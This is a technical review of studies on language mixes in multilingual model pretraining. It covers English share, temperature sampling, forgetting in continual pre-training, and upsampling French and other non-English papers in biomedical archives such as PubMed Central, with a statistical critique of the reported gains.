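Researchers disagree about whether limited capacity is the main cause of the curse of multilinguality. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* tests models that read text as images and so have no token vocabulary to share among languages. The 2026 study kept the amount of text per language fixed, but performance in the original languages still fell as the researchers added others. A larger model recovered the losses, which supports the capacity explanation.

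*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) shows that, in theory, the space a model uses to represent meaning needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, but its experiments still found a curse of multilinguality. *ÜberWeb* (2026) attributes much of the apparent curse to low-quality text. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (covered in the next section) also disputes that the number of languages is the main problem.

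### Starting from an existing model

Most of these scaling laws describe training from scratch, not continual pre-training. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using two-billion-parameter models, training some from scratch in a single language and continuing others from a model already trained on 420 languages. The continued models were ahead at first, and the models trained from scratch overtook them only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

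Touchent and colleagues' run of 33.6 billion tokens is far below that range, and the crossover comes even later for larger models. Continuing from an existing model is therefore probably the better choice for a medical team. But none of the formulas for repeated text account for the everyday French already in such a model's training. The first repeats of a French paper could improve the model's general French less than the formulas predict, while still teaching it medical vocabulary that was rare in its other training text.

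## Experiments on the language mix of general web text

In experiments on web text, a model's results in a language depend mainly on how much good text in that language it is trained on, and much less on the number of other languages in the mix. Adding English does little harm to other languages unless it replaces their text. The effect of upsampling other languages on English is less clear. In the most extensive experiments, English loss barely changed, but scores on English tests fell by 6 to 8 points. The researchers' explanation doesn't fit these results well.

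### Adding English and replacing other text with it

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on between 100 and 225 billion tokens of web text, covering up to 400 languages in the main experiments.

The researchers began with 30 languages from mC4 and varied the share of English in two ways. With a fixed total budget, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so more English left fewer tokens for the other languages. With a fixed non-English budget, every model trained on about 90 billion tokens in the other 29 languages, and English tokens were added to that. The table shows how this affected French.

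| English share | French tokens, fixed total budget | French tokens, fixed non-English budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 40% | 3.8 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 60% | 2.5 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 80% | 1.3 billion | Not tested |

Under the fixed total budget, the average validation loss in the other languages stayed about level until English reached roughly 40% of the mix, then rose. (The turning point is given as 50% in the paper's figure captions.) Under the fixed non-English budget, the loss hardly changed even when English reached 60%.

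At 60% English, French made up 2.6% of the text in both designs, but one model was trained on more than twice as much French as the other. The amount of text in a language therefore seems to matter more than its share of the mix. In the terms of the first section, the harm from English came from displacement. Some interference may still have occurred, because the models with extra English also trained for longer, and cross-lingual transfer from that English could have offset it.

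More English in the training data improved the English test scores, and scores in other languages didn't fall, even where the loss in those languages had risen. But models this small don't score far above guessing on some of the tests, so these tests could easily miss a modest decline. Even in English, the 3-billion-parameter models in a later experiment got only about 31% on a multilingual version of MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%.

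PubMed Central is about 98% English, far past the 40% mark. Repeating its other languages ten times would lower English to between 83% and 89%, still in the range where the other languages have too little text. More French should therefore help the model's French, if the French is new. These experiments provide little evidence about repeated text, because the models read only a small part of what was available. For example, they read at most 3.4 billion tokens of Chinese, while mC4 has about 39 billion.

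Foroutan and colleagues also tested which large language best supports smaller ones. They trained models on Slavic languages and on languages written in Cyrillic, with a growing share of the text in English, Russian or an even mix of the two. English and Russian worked about equally well up to a share of 50%. From 60%, when the smaller languages had little text left, Russian gave them a slightly lower loss. The mix did best overall. A developer with very few Portuguese papers might therefore gain more from extra Spanish papers than from extra English ones, though nobody has tested this on scientific text.

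### Temperature sampling with English held at 40%

In another experiment, which comes closer to upsampling, Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were always English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest other languages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. They divided these tokens by the natural distribution in half the runs and with a sampling temperature of 3.3 in the other half.

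Since every model read the same amount of English, displacement can't explain any difference in English results. Interference and transfer could.

| Other languages | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature 3.3 | English test score, natural | English test score, temperature 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
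| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1% | 42.4% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Upsampling other languages raised the English loss by at most 0.03, but the average score on nine English tests was much lower with upsampling.

With 25 languages, the model trained with temperature sampling did worse on all nine tests, by 3 points on the MMLU questions and 14 on XCodah, a test of common sense. The PAWS-X result is weak evidence because the test has two options and both models scored just below 50%, close to chance. On the other eight tests, temperature sampling led to lower scores at every number of languages.

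Foroutan and colleagues attribute the gap to transfer between languages. The natural distribution contains more text in large languages such as German and French, which resemble English and might help the model learn it. Temperature sampling removes some of that text.

The losses don't fit this explanation. If German and French had taught the model more English, it should also have become better at predicting English text, but with 25 languages the upsampled model had a slightly lower loss. The gap in English scores also grows less than this explanation implies. With 25 languages, the largest 25 receive all 60 billion tokens under either method, and only the division among them changes. With 400 languages, the largest 25 receive 55 billion tokens under the natural distribution and 22 billion under temperature sampling. Temperature sampling therefore takes far more text from them when there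 are 400 languages, but the gap is 7.5 points, compared with 6.9 when there are 25.

The experiment that Foroutan and colleagues cite in support is hard to interpret. They trained models on more than 1,800 languages, excluding English, and varied the share of the smallest ones from 6% to 33%. According to their main text, English loss fell when the large languages had a larger share, but the caption of the matching figure states the opposite. The caption of a table of correlations, taken literally, also means that English loss was higher in models trained on more Germanic, Romance and Slavic text. Even if the main text is right, the shares of the large languages mostly rose and fell together, so the experiment can't show that German or French in particular lowered the loss.

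Two models of the same size that are trained on the same amount of English and reach the same English loss would normally get similar scores. A steady gap of 6 to 8 points suggests that something else differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the English text itself or the testing procedure. This explanation is a guess, but concluding that upsampling other languages lowers English scores this much would be rash until someone repeats the comparison.

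Upsampling more clearly harmed performance in other large languages. As the number of languages rose from 25 to 400, loss in the largest 25 rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling and stayed level under the natural distribution. Most of the rise probably occurred because the added languages displaced text in the existing ones, since it was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues kept the text for the existing languages constant. They attribute the rest to noisy text in the smallest languages.

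Equal shares of training text may not be the best choice, even for a developer who cares equally about every language. *Language Exposure Matters* reports tests of small models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. A model with a third of its text in each language averaged 46.2 across the three, and one with 80% English averaged 46.5. Mixes led by Dutch or Chinese did best when that language had 60%. The differences are tiny, but they don't support treating an even split as the safe choice.

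### A null result on the order of languages

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether a model learns better if its languages arrive in stages. They compared four schedules for a 3-billion-parameter model:

- all languages from the start
- English alone for the first quarter of training, then all languages
- English alone for a quarter, then English with Arabic, Chinese and Russian for a quarter, then all languages
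- English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian for the first quarter, then all languages

Average loss in the remaining languages ended up about the same under all four schedules, even though three of them left those languages out for a quarter or half of training. Loss in English was lower under the schedules that began with it, but mostly because those schedules also contained more English. Each time a schedule added new languages, loss in the earlier ones jumped and then recovered.

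Foroutan and colleagues didn't test anything like Cooldown, the schedule that upsamples small languages early and then returns to the natural distribution, so their result doesn't contradict Cooldown's good results. All their staged schedules began with large languages and added the small ones later, which is closer to Order Matters. Their result is good evidence that holding back small languages doesn't help on web text, but it leaves open whether briefly upsampling them at the start would.

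### Better text at the same share

The effect of a language mix also depends on the quality of the text. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), the DatologyAI Team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. They compared ordinary web text with text they had selected and rewritten. All the authors work for DatologyAI, whose business is preparing training data, so they were testing their own methods.

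Better non-English text raised English scores for 12 of the 13 languages, by an average of 1.2%. This gain is relative, so a model that scored 50% would rise to 50.6%. Because English and the other language each stayed at half of the training text, the result doesn't directly measure the effect of upsampling. It does show that the quality of text in another language can slightly change how much that text helps or harms English scores.

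The effect in the other direction was larger. Better English text raised scores in the other language by a relative 3.9% on average, with gains in 12 of 13 cases. Spanish, French and German gained about 8.6%, Hindi and Arabic about 3.9%. Improving both halves raised scores in the other language by 16.9% over ordinary web text, so good English text was no substitute for good text in the language itself.

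The team then did larger training runs of one trillion tokens, with 7.75% of the text in the 13 other languages. That share rose from 5% in the first stage to 20% in the last. The resulting models matched or beat open models trained with several times as much compute. Because the models also differed in many other ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language mix. But the results make it plausible that a model can perform well in a language that makes up a small share of its training text, as long as that share amounts to enough text. In these runs, it was about 6 billion tokens per language.

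Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) went further in favouring one language. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes their model, Soofi S, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. They raised German to 15.3% of the text they prepared for the second training phase. Soofi S had the highest average scores in both English and German among the fully open models they compared, so a strong emphasis on German is evidently compatible with good performance in English. They copied the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano so that they could compare the effects of the two models' training data. But the data differ in much more than the amount of German, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of upsampling.

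### Two views of the curse of multilinguality

Foroutan and colleagues saw no significant curse of multilinguality in models of this size, while ATLAS, by Longpre and colleagues, found a moderate one. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams divided the text differently.

Under the natural distribution, the 375 languages that Foroutan and colleagues added to the first 25 received about 5 billion of the 60 billion non-English tokens, and the last 200 received almost none. Languages with so little data are unlikely to hurt a model's performance much. The ATLAS formula, in contrast, assumes that every language gets an equal share, so each new language competes with the others on equal terms.

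The two sets of experiments also differ in whether English's share of the mix stays fixed. Foroutan and colleagues kept it at 40%. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which takes two of its language sets from ATLAS, English falls from 19% of the mix with 12 languages to 10% with 50 and 6% with 200. If performance in English drops in a design like this, part of the reason may be that the model trains on less English text.

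If the amount of English is fixed, the ATLAS formula predicts that adding languages does very little harm. Going from 25 languages to 400 multiplies the part of the loss that comes from limited model size by about 1.36, and the part that comes from limited text by about 0.90. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of English, using the constants fitted to English web text, these changes are roughly +0.02 and −0.02, so they almost cancel out. This calculation is crude because those constants come from English-only training and the languages didn't have equal shares, but it agrees with the flat English losses under the natural distribution.

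The two teams also asked different questions. Longpre and colleagues asked how much extra computing a developer needs to serve more languages equally well, while Foroutan and colleagues asked whether adding languages hurts performance in those already included. Adding languages can require a good deal of extra computing and still hardly hurt performance in the original ones.

Their explanations still differ. Foroutan and colleagues blame limited capacity when languages keep their natural shares, and poor data when developers upsample very small languages. The DatologyAI Team goes further, attributing the curse largely to correctable flaws in the data. The team's evidence shows that better data helps, but its controlled experiments trained each model on only two languages, so they can't show that the curse would disappear in a model with many.

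### When fine-tuning changes the best mix

The language mix that gives the best results after pre-training may not give the best results in the finished model. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues at the company LightOn found this with search models in *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026). They trained the multilingual encoder mmBERT to match questions with relevant documents. They first trained it on a very large set of pairs, most of them machine-translated from English into eight languages, then fine-tuned it on a smaller, better set.

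They varied the share of English in the large set and tested the models before and after fine-tuning. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| English share | English search, before | English search, after | Multilingual search, before | Multilingual search, after | Long documents, before | Long documents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.1 | 55.7 | 42.8 | 58.7 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| 40% | 46.4 | 55.8 | 44.1 | 58.6 | 51.1 | 65.8 |
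| 60% | 47.3 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 58.9 | 51.5 | 65.9 |
| 100% | 49.8 | 55.9 | 35.0 | 58.5 | 44.5 | 65.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the English-only model led by almost 4 points in English but did much worse on the multilingual tests. After fine-tuning, its English lead over the 20% mix was 0.1 points, and its deficit in multilingual search had nearly disappeared. Sourty and colleagues chose the 20% mix because it had the best overall average, mostly due to its results on long documents.

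The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the models with 20% and 40% English had twice as many training steps before fine-tuning as the other two. Training a search model on translated pairs is also very different from teaching a language model to predict text. The experiment is mainly useful as a warning that the effect of a language mix can depend on when it is measured. A medical team that will later fine-tune its model on questions in several languages should compare mixes both before and after that step. If the team fine-tunes only in English, the differences between mixes may not shrink in the same way.

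### Forgetting in continual pre-training

Foroutan and colleagues trained every model from scratch. A medical team usually starts from a trained model, which already has English to lose.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, continued the training of three models in 12 ways each. Each run made two passes over roughly 100 million tokens of text in a group of four or five languages. Some runs used ordinary text and others used pairs of translated sentences. Half of all the runs also included 50 million tokens of computer code. The researchers then tested the models on sorting short texts into seven topics. The table gives the results in English for two of the models and two of the language groups.

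| English accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.4 | 40.2 |
| **Chinese, Cebuano, Marathi, Zulu and Khmer** | | |
| Ordinary text | 61.8 | 23.0 |
| Ordinary text and code | 78.4 | 41.7 |
| Translated pairs | 71.6 | 42.2 |
| Translated pairs and code | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| **German, Belarusian, Maori, Kyrgyz and Chichewa** | | |
| Ordinary text | 65.2 | 44.6 |
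| Ordinary text and code | 71.1 | 44.1 |
| Translated pairs | 74.5 | 41.7 |
| Translated pairs and code | 67.2 | 51.0 |

Training on ordinary text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's English score by 13 to 17 points. Llama-2-7B started with a much lower English score, which fell sharply with one group of languages and rose slightly with the other. The test has only about 200 items per language, so chance could explain differences of a few points, but not the largest drops.

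Llama-3.1-8B got worse at most of the new languages as well as at English, so English did not simply lose out to them. After training on ordinary text in the first group, its accuracy fell from 75% to 62% in Chinese and from 64% to 42% in Khmer. Two passes over a small amount of text seem to have damaged the model generally. Adding code repaired much of the damage, perhaps because it made the training text more like what the model had seen before. It is unclear how much English was in the mix. Li, Ji and colleagues name five languages in each of these groups but count six in the ordinary text, so the sixth may well be English.

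The results here also depend on the test. Training on translated pairs harmed Llama-3.1-8B's topic classification less than training on ordinary text did, but it harmed translation much more. For translation into English from the languages with the most text, the model's score fell from 28.0 to 7.5 BLEU after training on translated pairs, and to 25.5 after training on ordinary text. The model trained on pairs tended to finish a translation and then continue in another language.

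A much larger run with plenty of English in the mix did far less harm. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes further training on 120 billion tokens, 55% in English and 45% in Indian languages. On MILU, an exam-style test, the English score fell by 1.7 points, from 65.6% to 63.9%, while seven Indian languages gained between 7 and 14 points. Hindi's score, the highest of the Indian languages at the start, fell by 1.8 points, although the developers wanted to improve it too.

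So performance in a language can drop slightly during continual pre-training even when the training mix includes that language. The developers had no version trained on English alone for comparison, so it is unclear whether the small drop in English came from the Indian languages or from further training in general. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which covers the same test, adds that a second mix with a higher share of Indian languages didn't improve the overall result. The team then planned each language's share based on how much the language had improved, how good its sources were and how often the team would have to repeat those sources.

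Replay, the usual precaution of mixing some of the old data into the new, can work with very little old data. In an extreme case from speech recognition, *MEUSLI* (2026) trained a 28-language system further on Ukrainian alone, and the system's word error rate in Spanish rose from 4% to 90%. Adding just 1,000 recordings from each of the old languages brought the error rates almost back to their original levels, and the system still learned Ukrainian. Predicting text is a different task, so it may require different amounts.

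The choice of old text to replay also affects how much a model forgets. In experiments on factual knowledge, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the same amount of old text, and the one that covered a wider range of facts led to less forgetting. Many medical teams don't have the data their general model was trained on. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), they can instead replay text that the model generates before the new training begins, which worked as well as real data in the paper's experiments. The replayed text would presumably need to include Arabic or Swahili if the model must keep those languages.

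### From web pages to scientific papers

Upsampling other languages in PubMed Central poses less risk to a model's English than most of these experiments imply. Even after tenfold upsampling, English would make up well over 80% of the text, compared with 40% in the temperature-sampling experiment and 55% in the run with Indian languages. The risk is greater for languages that the archive barely contains, since neither the English papers nor the repeated French ones would train the model in them.

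The benefit to French is harder to reproduce with scientific text, because web text is far more plentiful. The DatologyAI models were trained on about 6 billion tokens in each of their 13 languages. If the 90,000 or so non-English articles in PubMed Central average 10,000 tokens, they contain less than one billion tokens in total. A developer can match the language shares in these experiments by repeating papers, but can't match the amount of new text, and the results of Foroutan and colleagues suggest that the amount is what matters.

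Scientific papers are higher in quality than general web text. Foroutan and colleagues blame noisy pages for the harm from upsampling very small languages, and an archive of edited articles has few of these. The closest equivalents would be papers with the wrong language label and badly scanned pages.

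## Experiments on upsampling within biomedical archives

Only one published experiment seems to have repeated papers in a minority language within a scientific archive and then tested the model in that language. After training on a mix that repeated every article containing French ten times, the model answered 40.5% of French pharmacy questions correctly, up from 38.3% before this training. That gain is about seven questions, which could easily be chance. Other experiments with scarce medical text had clearer results, but they repeated text on a subject rather than in a language, or added new text instead of repeating it.

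### Japanese medical text and Japanese Wikipedia

In *Pre-training technique to localize medical BERT and enhance biomedical BERT*, Wada, Takeda and colleagues (2020) wanted a Japanese medical model but had little text to train it on. Most articles in Japanese medical journals are available only as PDFs, and searching across the journals requires a subscription. They instead combined 15 digital reference works for doctors, totaling 18 million words, with the 550 million words of Japanese Wikipedia.

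Wada and colleagues trained a BERT model, a type of encoder that learns by filling in hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another in the original text. They split the medical and Wikipedia collections into 10-megabyte files, then repeatedly drew ten files at random from each and made training examples from them. Medical text therefore made up about half of the training text, although it was only about 3% of the combined collection.

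The researchers also changed the vocabulary. A token list built from the natural mix would come almost entirely from Wikipedia, so the model would have to break many medical terms into fragments. They therefore repeated the medical text until it was as large as Wikipedia before building the list. This changed about a quarter of the entries.

They tested the models on sorting 2,475 articles from a medical manual into 22 categories of disease.

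| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese Wikipedia | 82.3 |
| Medical text | 84.4 |
| Wikipedia, then medical text | 84.6 |
| Both together, medical text upsampled | 85.6 |
| Both together, medical text upsampled, new vocabulary | 87.2 |

Upsampling alone beat the usual two-step training by only one point, while scores varied by 1 to 3 points across five splits of the data. The new vocabulary improved scores more than upsampling did. Wada and colleagues didn't train a Japanese model on both collections in their natural proportions, so some of the gain may come from training on both at once rather than from upsampling.

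Their experiment with English text came closer to isolating the effect. They trained models on all PubMed abstracts, either in the ordinary way or with equal amounts of text from two groups: 280 million words on human disease and 2.8 billion words on everything else. The balanced model was therefore trained on each disease abstract about ten times as often as on each of the others. Over five runs, it averaged 83.9 on ten English tasks, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary model. Scores on clinical text improved slightly, and scores on other biomedical text didn't fall. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect, because the new method also paired passages from a wider range of documents.

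Training must have repeated the Japanese model's medical text several hundred times, since it covered up to 33 billion tokens and half of them came from those 18 million words. Scaling laws for ordinary language models suggest using far fewer repetitions. An encoder may tolerate more because different words can be masked each time a sentence is repeated.

The Japanese experiment, however, upsampled a subject rather than a language. All of its text was in Japanese, so the model could learn the language from Wikipedia and needed the repeated text only for medicine. The English papers in PubMed Central already contain plenty of medicine, so a model trained on the archive needs the repeated French papers to learn French.

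### PubMed text in several languages

In *MDAPT*, Jørgensen, Hartmann and colleagues (2021) varied the language of medical text while keeping the amount fixed. They further trained mBERT, a general multilingual encoder, separately on three collections of about 10 million sentences each. The first held only English PubMed abstracts. The other two both included the same 3.2 million sentences from PubMed abstracts and titles in eight languages, and the rest was English abstracts in one and general Wikipedia text in the other.

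They then fine-tuned each model to mark terms such as diseases and drugs in medical text. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over five runs. F1 falls when a model misses terms or marks the wrong ones.

| F1 score | Before further training | English PubMed only | Eight languages and extra English | Eight languages and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 58.2 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Romanian | 73.9 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
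| Portuguese | 72.4 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Spanish | 88.4 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| English | 86.1 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

Training on English abstracts alone barely improved the French and Romanian scores. Replacing up to a third of those abstracts with text in several languages raised the French, Romanian and Portuguese scores by just under a point each and left Spanish about the same. The English score didn't fall, although the model had fewer English sentences to learn from. These differences are small but consistent with the experiments on web text, where adding text in a language improved results in that language with little loss in English.

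The medical content seems to matter too. Jørgensen and colleagues also trained models on financial text in several languages, and these did no better than the original mBERT on the medical tests.

Results were more mixed when each model had to find the translation of a medical sentence without any fine-tuning. The original mBERT matched English sentences to their Russian translations 70% of the time. This rose to 82% after training on English abstracts and 91% after training on eight languages and extra English. From Russian to English, however, training on English alone worked best. From Portuguese to English, accuracy fell from 87% to 77% after training on either collection. A developer who checked only one direction could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which mix is better.

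The core collection was new text, so the experiment can't show whether repeating a few papers would have worked as well. mBERT is also far smaller than the models medical teams now train, and it fills in hidden words instead of generating text.

### BioMistral's extra non-English papers

BioMistral is closer to current practice. Labrak and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model with seven billion parameters, and aimed to train it for about one and a half passes over 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central. They selected non-English papers first, although Touchent and colleagues describe this as upsampling.

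How much this changed the language mix depends on whether the ambiguous 98.75% English figure describes the chosen papers or the pool they came from. If it describes the chosen papers, only about 18,000 of the 1.47 million documents were in other languages, and at average length they would hold less than 40 million tokens across nine languages. If it describes the pool, the non-English share of the sample was higher, but not by much. For example, a pool twice the size of the sample could have raised that share to 2.5% at most.

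BioMistral scored higher than Mistral on eight of ten medical tests in English when both models saw three worked examples before each question. But BioMistral's average was lower, at 50.3% compared with Mistral's 51.2%, entirely because of PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. BioMistral scored 37.6% on PubMedQA, while Mistral scored 72.2%. On the other nine tests, BioMistral scored an average of 2.8 points higher.

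Labrak and colleagues suspect that the uneven numbers of yes, no and maybe answers caused BioMistral's low PubMedQA score. The model can probably still interpret abstracts, since a compressed copy scored 61.7% on the same test and the full model reached 77.5% after fine-tuning on each test's training questions, slightly above Mistral's 75.7%.

They then ran both models on machine translations of the ten tests. The table gives the published averages and the calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 20 points.

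| Language | Mistral, accuracy (%) | BioMistral, accuracy (%) | Estimated gain in this language alone | Mistral, calibration error | BioMistral, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30.1 | 29.9 | −0.2 | 16.6 | 13.9 |
| Chinese | 33.2 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| French | 36.3 | 37.1 | 2.6 | 16.8 | 13.5 |
| German | 37.6 | 38.7 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 15.2 |
| Portuguese | 38.3 | 39.4 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
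| Russian | 38.5 | 39.8 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Spanish | 39.1 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 16.7 | 14.0 |

The published accuracies appear to contain a mistake. From Chinese onwards, each row for the open models looks like a running average of that language and those above it. On the medical genetics questions, for example, the spread of BioMistral's scores across three runs grows from 2.2 points in Arabic to 9.7 in French, which is what averaging across several languages would produce. The scores for GPT-3.5 don't show this pattern.

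If these are running averages, the Spanish row is the average for all seven languages, and BioMistral's overall gain is 1.3 points. The estimated gains in the table come from undoing the averaging and are rough, since rounding could shift the lower rows by about a point. They suggest no improvement in Arabic or Chinese and an improvement of 1 to 3 points in the five European languages.

That pattern could have two causes. The extra papers in languages such as French and German may have helped, or the English papers may have improved the model's medical knowledge in languages it already handled fairly well. Labrak and colleagues could have separated the two by training another model on the same number of tokens without favouring non-English papers, but they didn't. The second cause could easily explain most of the gain, because there was so little non-English text. Without PubMedQA, the average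 gain across the seven languages is about 1.5 points, roughly half the gain in English.

Calibration improved in every language except Chinese, but this is poor evidence that the extra papers helped. It improved as much in Arabic, where accuracy didn't rise at all, as in Spanish. A model can also be well calibrated with little medical knowledge. MedAlpaca, a weaker medical model, had a calibration error of only 4 to 8 points in these languages.

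### French papers in Biomed-Enriched

*Biomed-Enriched* is the only one of these studies that repeated papers in a minority language and also trained a model on the unmodified archive. Touchent and colleagues used two models, Llama-3.1-70B and a small version of XLM-R, to grade paragraphs for teaching value and label them by type (such as study, review or clinical case) and subject (clinical, biomedical or other).

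According to the paper, both models also labelled the language of each paragraph. But the instructions printed in its appendix cover only the other three labels, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the language labels were. It's therefore unclear how reliably the method found French, or how often it mislabelled other languages as French.

The labels let the team build seven versions of the archive:

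- BE-Base, the archive as it is
- BE-French, with every article that contains French repeated ten times
- BE-Clinical, with articles mainly about patient care repeated ten times
- BE-ClinicalCase, with articles that contain at least one paragraph of a case report repeated ten times
- BE-Educational, without the paragraphs that scored below 3 for teaching value
- BE-Prefix, with each paragraph's labels written in front of it
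- BE-All, which combines the filter, the labels and all three kinds of repetition

For each version, they trained a copy of OLMo2-7B on 33.6 billion tokens with identical settings. They started from a checkpoint saved before OLMo2's final, knowledge-focused stage of training so that differences between the versions would be easier to see.

BE-French added English as well as French, because the team repeated whole articles to keep paragraphs in context. An English article with a French abstract counted as an article containing French. If such an article has 5,000 words, 250 of them French, including it ten times instead of once adds 2,250 words of French and 42,750 words of English. The paper doesn't report the number of French paragraphs or of articles that contain them, so readers can't work out French's final share of the training text.

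### A gain of seven questions

The only French test was *FrenchMedMCQA* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2023), which contains 3,105 questions from real French pharmacy exams. Each question has five options, and some have more than one right answer. The test portion has 622 questions, of which 321 have a single right answer.

Touchent and colleagues report 40.5% for BE-French and 38.32% for OLMo2 before the further training. They don't give the number of questions, but they appear to have used the 321 with a single answer. Out of 321 questions, 123 right answers give 38.32% and 130 give 40.5%. No whole number of right answers out of 622 gives 38.32%.

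A score on so few questions is imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 40% on 321 questions, the standard error is 2.7 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 3.9 points, nearly twice the gap. Even if the test had used all 622 questions, the standard error of each score would be 2.0 points.

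The scores aren't fully independent, because both models answered the same questions. The significance of the difference depends on how many questions one model got right and the other got wrong. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if BE-French had gained seven questions and lost none, but could easily explain the result if it had gained 37 and lost 30. By the usual 5% standard, a net gain of seven is statistically significant only if the models differed on nine questions or fewer. After 33.6 billion tokens of further training, they probably differed on many more.

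Touchent and colleagues write that BE-French did significantly better than both OLMo2 and BE-Base. The published numbers don't support this for OLMo2, and the paper gives no French score for BE-Base. A chart in the paper shows BE-French ahead of the other versions, but that lead is on the same 321 questions and could also be due to chance.

BE-Base is the more important comparison because it had as much medical training as BE-French, whereas the gap between BE-French and OLMo2 also includes whatever BE-French learned from English papers. In the first trials on FrenchMedMCQA, Labrak and colleagues found that the best English medical encoder scored 38.7% on a measure that gives partial credit, while CamemBERT, a general French encoder, scored 36.2% at best. That gap is also small, but it fits the idea that English medical text helps with French questions.

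A more precise test wouldn't have required another training run. FrenchMedMCQA has 1,080 questions with a single right answer, and a team that trains on none of them could test on nearly all of them, which would cut the standard error to about 1.5 points. Validation loss on unseen French papers would be even more sensitive, because each paper contains thousands of tokens to predict, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become more useful to a French pharmacist.

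### The missing English scores

Touchent and colleagues tested their models on English medical exams, but the results table leaves out BE-French. It is therefore unknown how much, if at all, repeating French articles worsens performance in English or anything else.

The two clinical versions give some idea of how repeating part of an archive can affect the rest. MedQA uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Professional Medicine and College Biology are two of the six medical subjects in MMLU. The question counts come from Labrak and colleagues, who used the same tests for BioMistral.

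| Accuracy (%) | Questions | OLMo2, before | BE-Base | BE-Clinical | BE-ClinicalCase | BE-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| Professional Medicine | 272 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| College Biology | 144 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Average of all nine tests | 7,045 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 |

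Repeating clinical articles ten times raised the Professional Medicine score by 4 points compared with BE-Base and lowered MedQA by 2.9 points and MedMCQA by about 2.5. The paper highlights the gain, but there is more evidence for the losses. The gain is 11 questions out of 272, roughly one standard error of the difference. The loss on MedMCQA is more than two standard errors, because that test has over 4,000 questions. Both clinical versions also lost about the same amount on both large tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

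The gain is also hard to explain. Touchent and colleagues suggest that clinical text improves a model's reasoning about patients, but the model's score fell on MedQA, which also has long questions about individual patients. A real improvement in clinical reasoning should have raised the scores on both tests.

These results suggest that repeating part of an archive ten times can lower scores elsewhere by a few points, even within medicine. Repeating French articles could lower them much less, because PubMed Central has far fewer French articles than articles about patient care.

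BE-All included the repeated French articles and still had the highest average in English, at 61.1% compared with 60.4% for BE-Base. So if repeating French did hurt English, the other changes made up for it. However, the lead could easily be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The filter for teaching value is a likely candidate, since BE-Educational alone gained about a point on both MedQA and MedMCQA.

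Each version was also trained only once. Wada et al. and Jørgensen et al. repeated some of their experiments from different random starting points, which shows how much scores vary by chance. Doing the same with a seven-billion-parameter model is expensive.

### Later work and replications

A second version of *Biomed-Enriched* came out in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its abstract keeps the 4-point gain from clinical articles, the gain of about a point from filtering, and the claim that the combined version needs only a third of the training tokens, and it adds results for encoders. The abstract lists labels for type, subject and teaching value but not for language, and it doesn't mention French. The French result is no longer among the paper's headline findings, though this doesn't mean it was wrong.

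Two of the same researchers, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), later took a different approach to building a French medical model in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. They collected 10 billion tokens of French medical text, including 7 billion from articles, clinical guidelines and theses. Since all the text was already in French, they upsampled for quality instead, repeating articles with many high-quality paragraphs.

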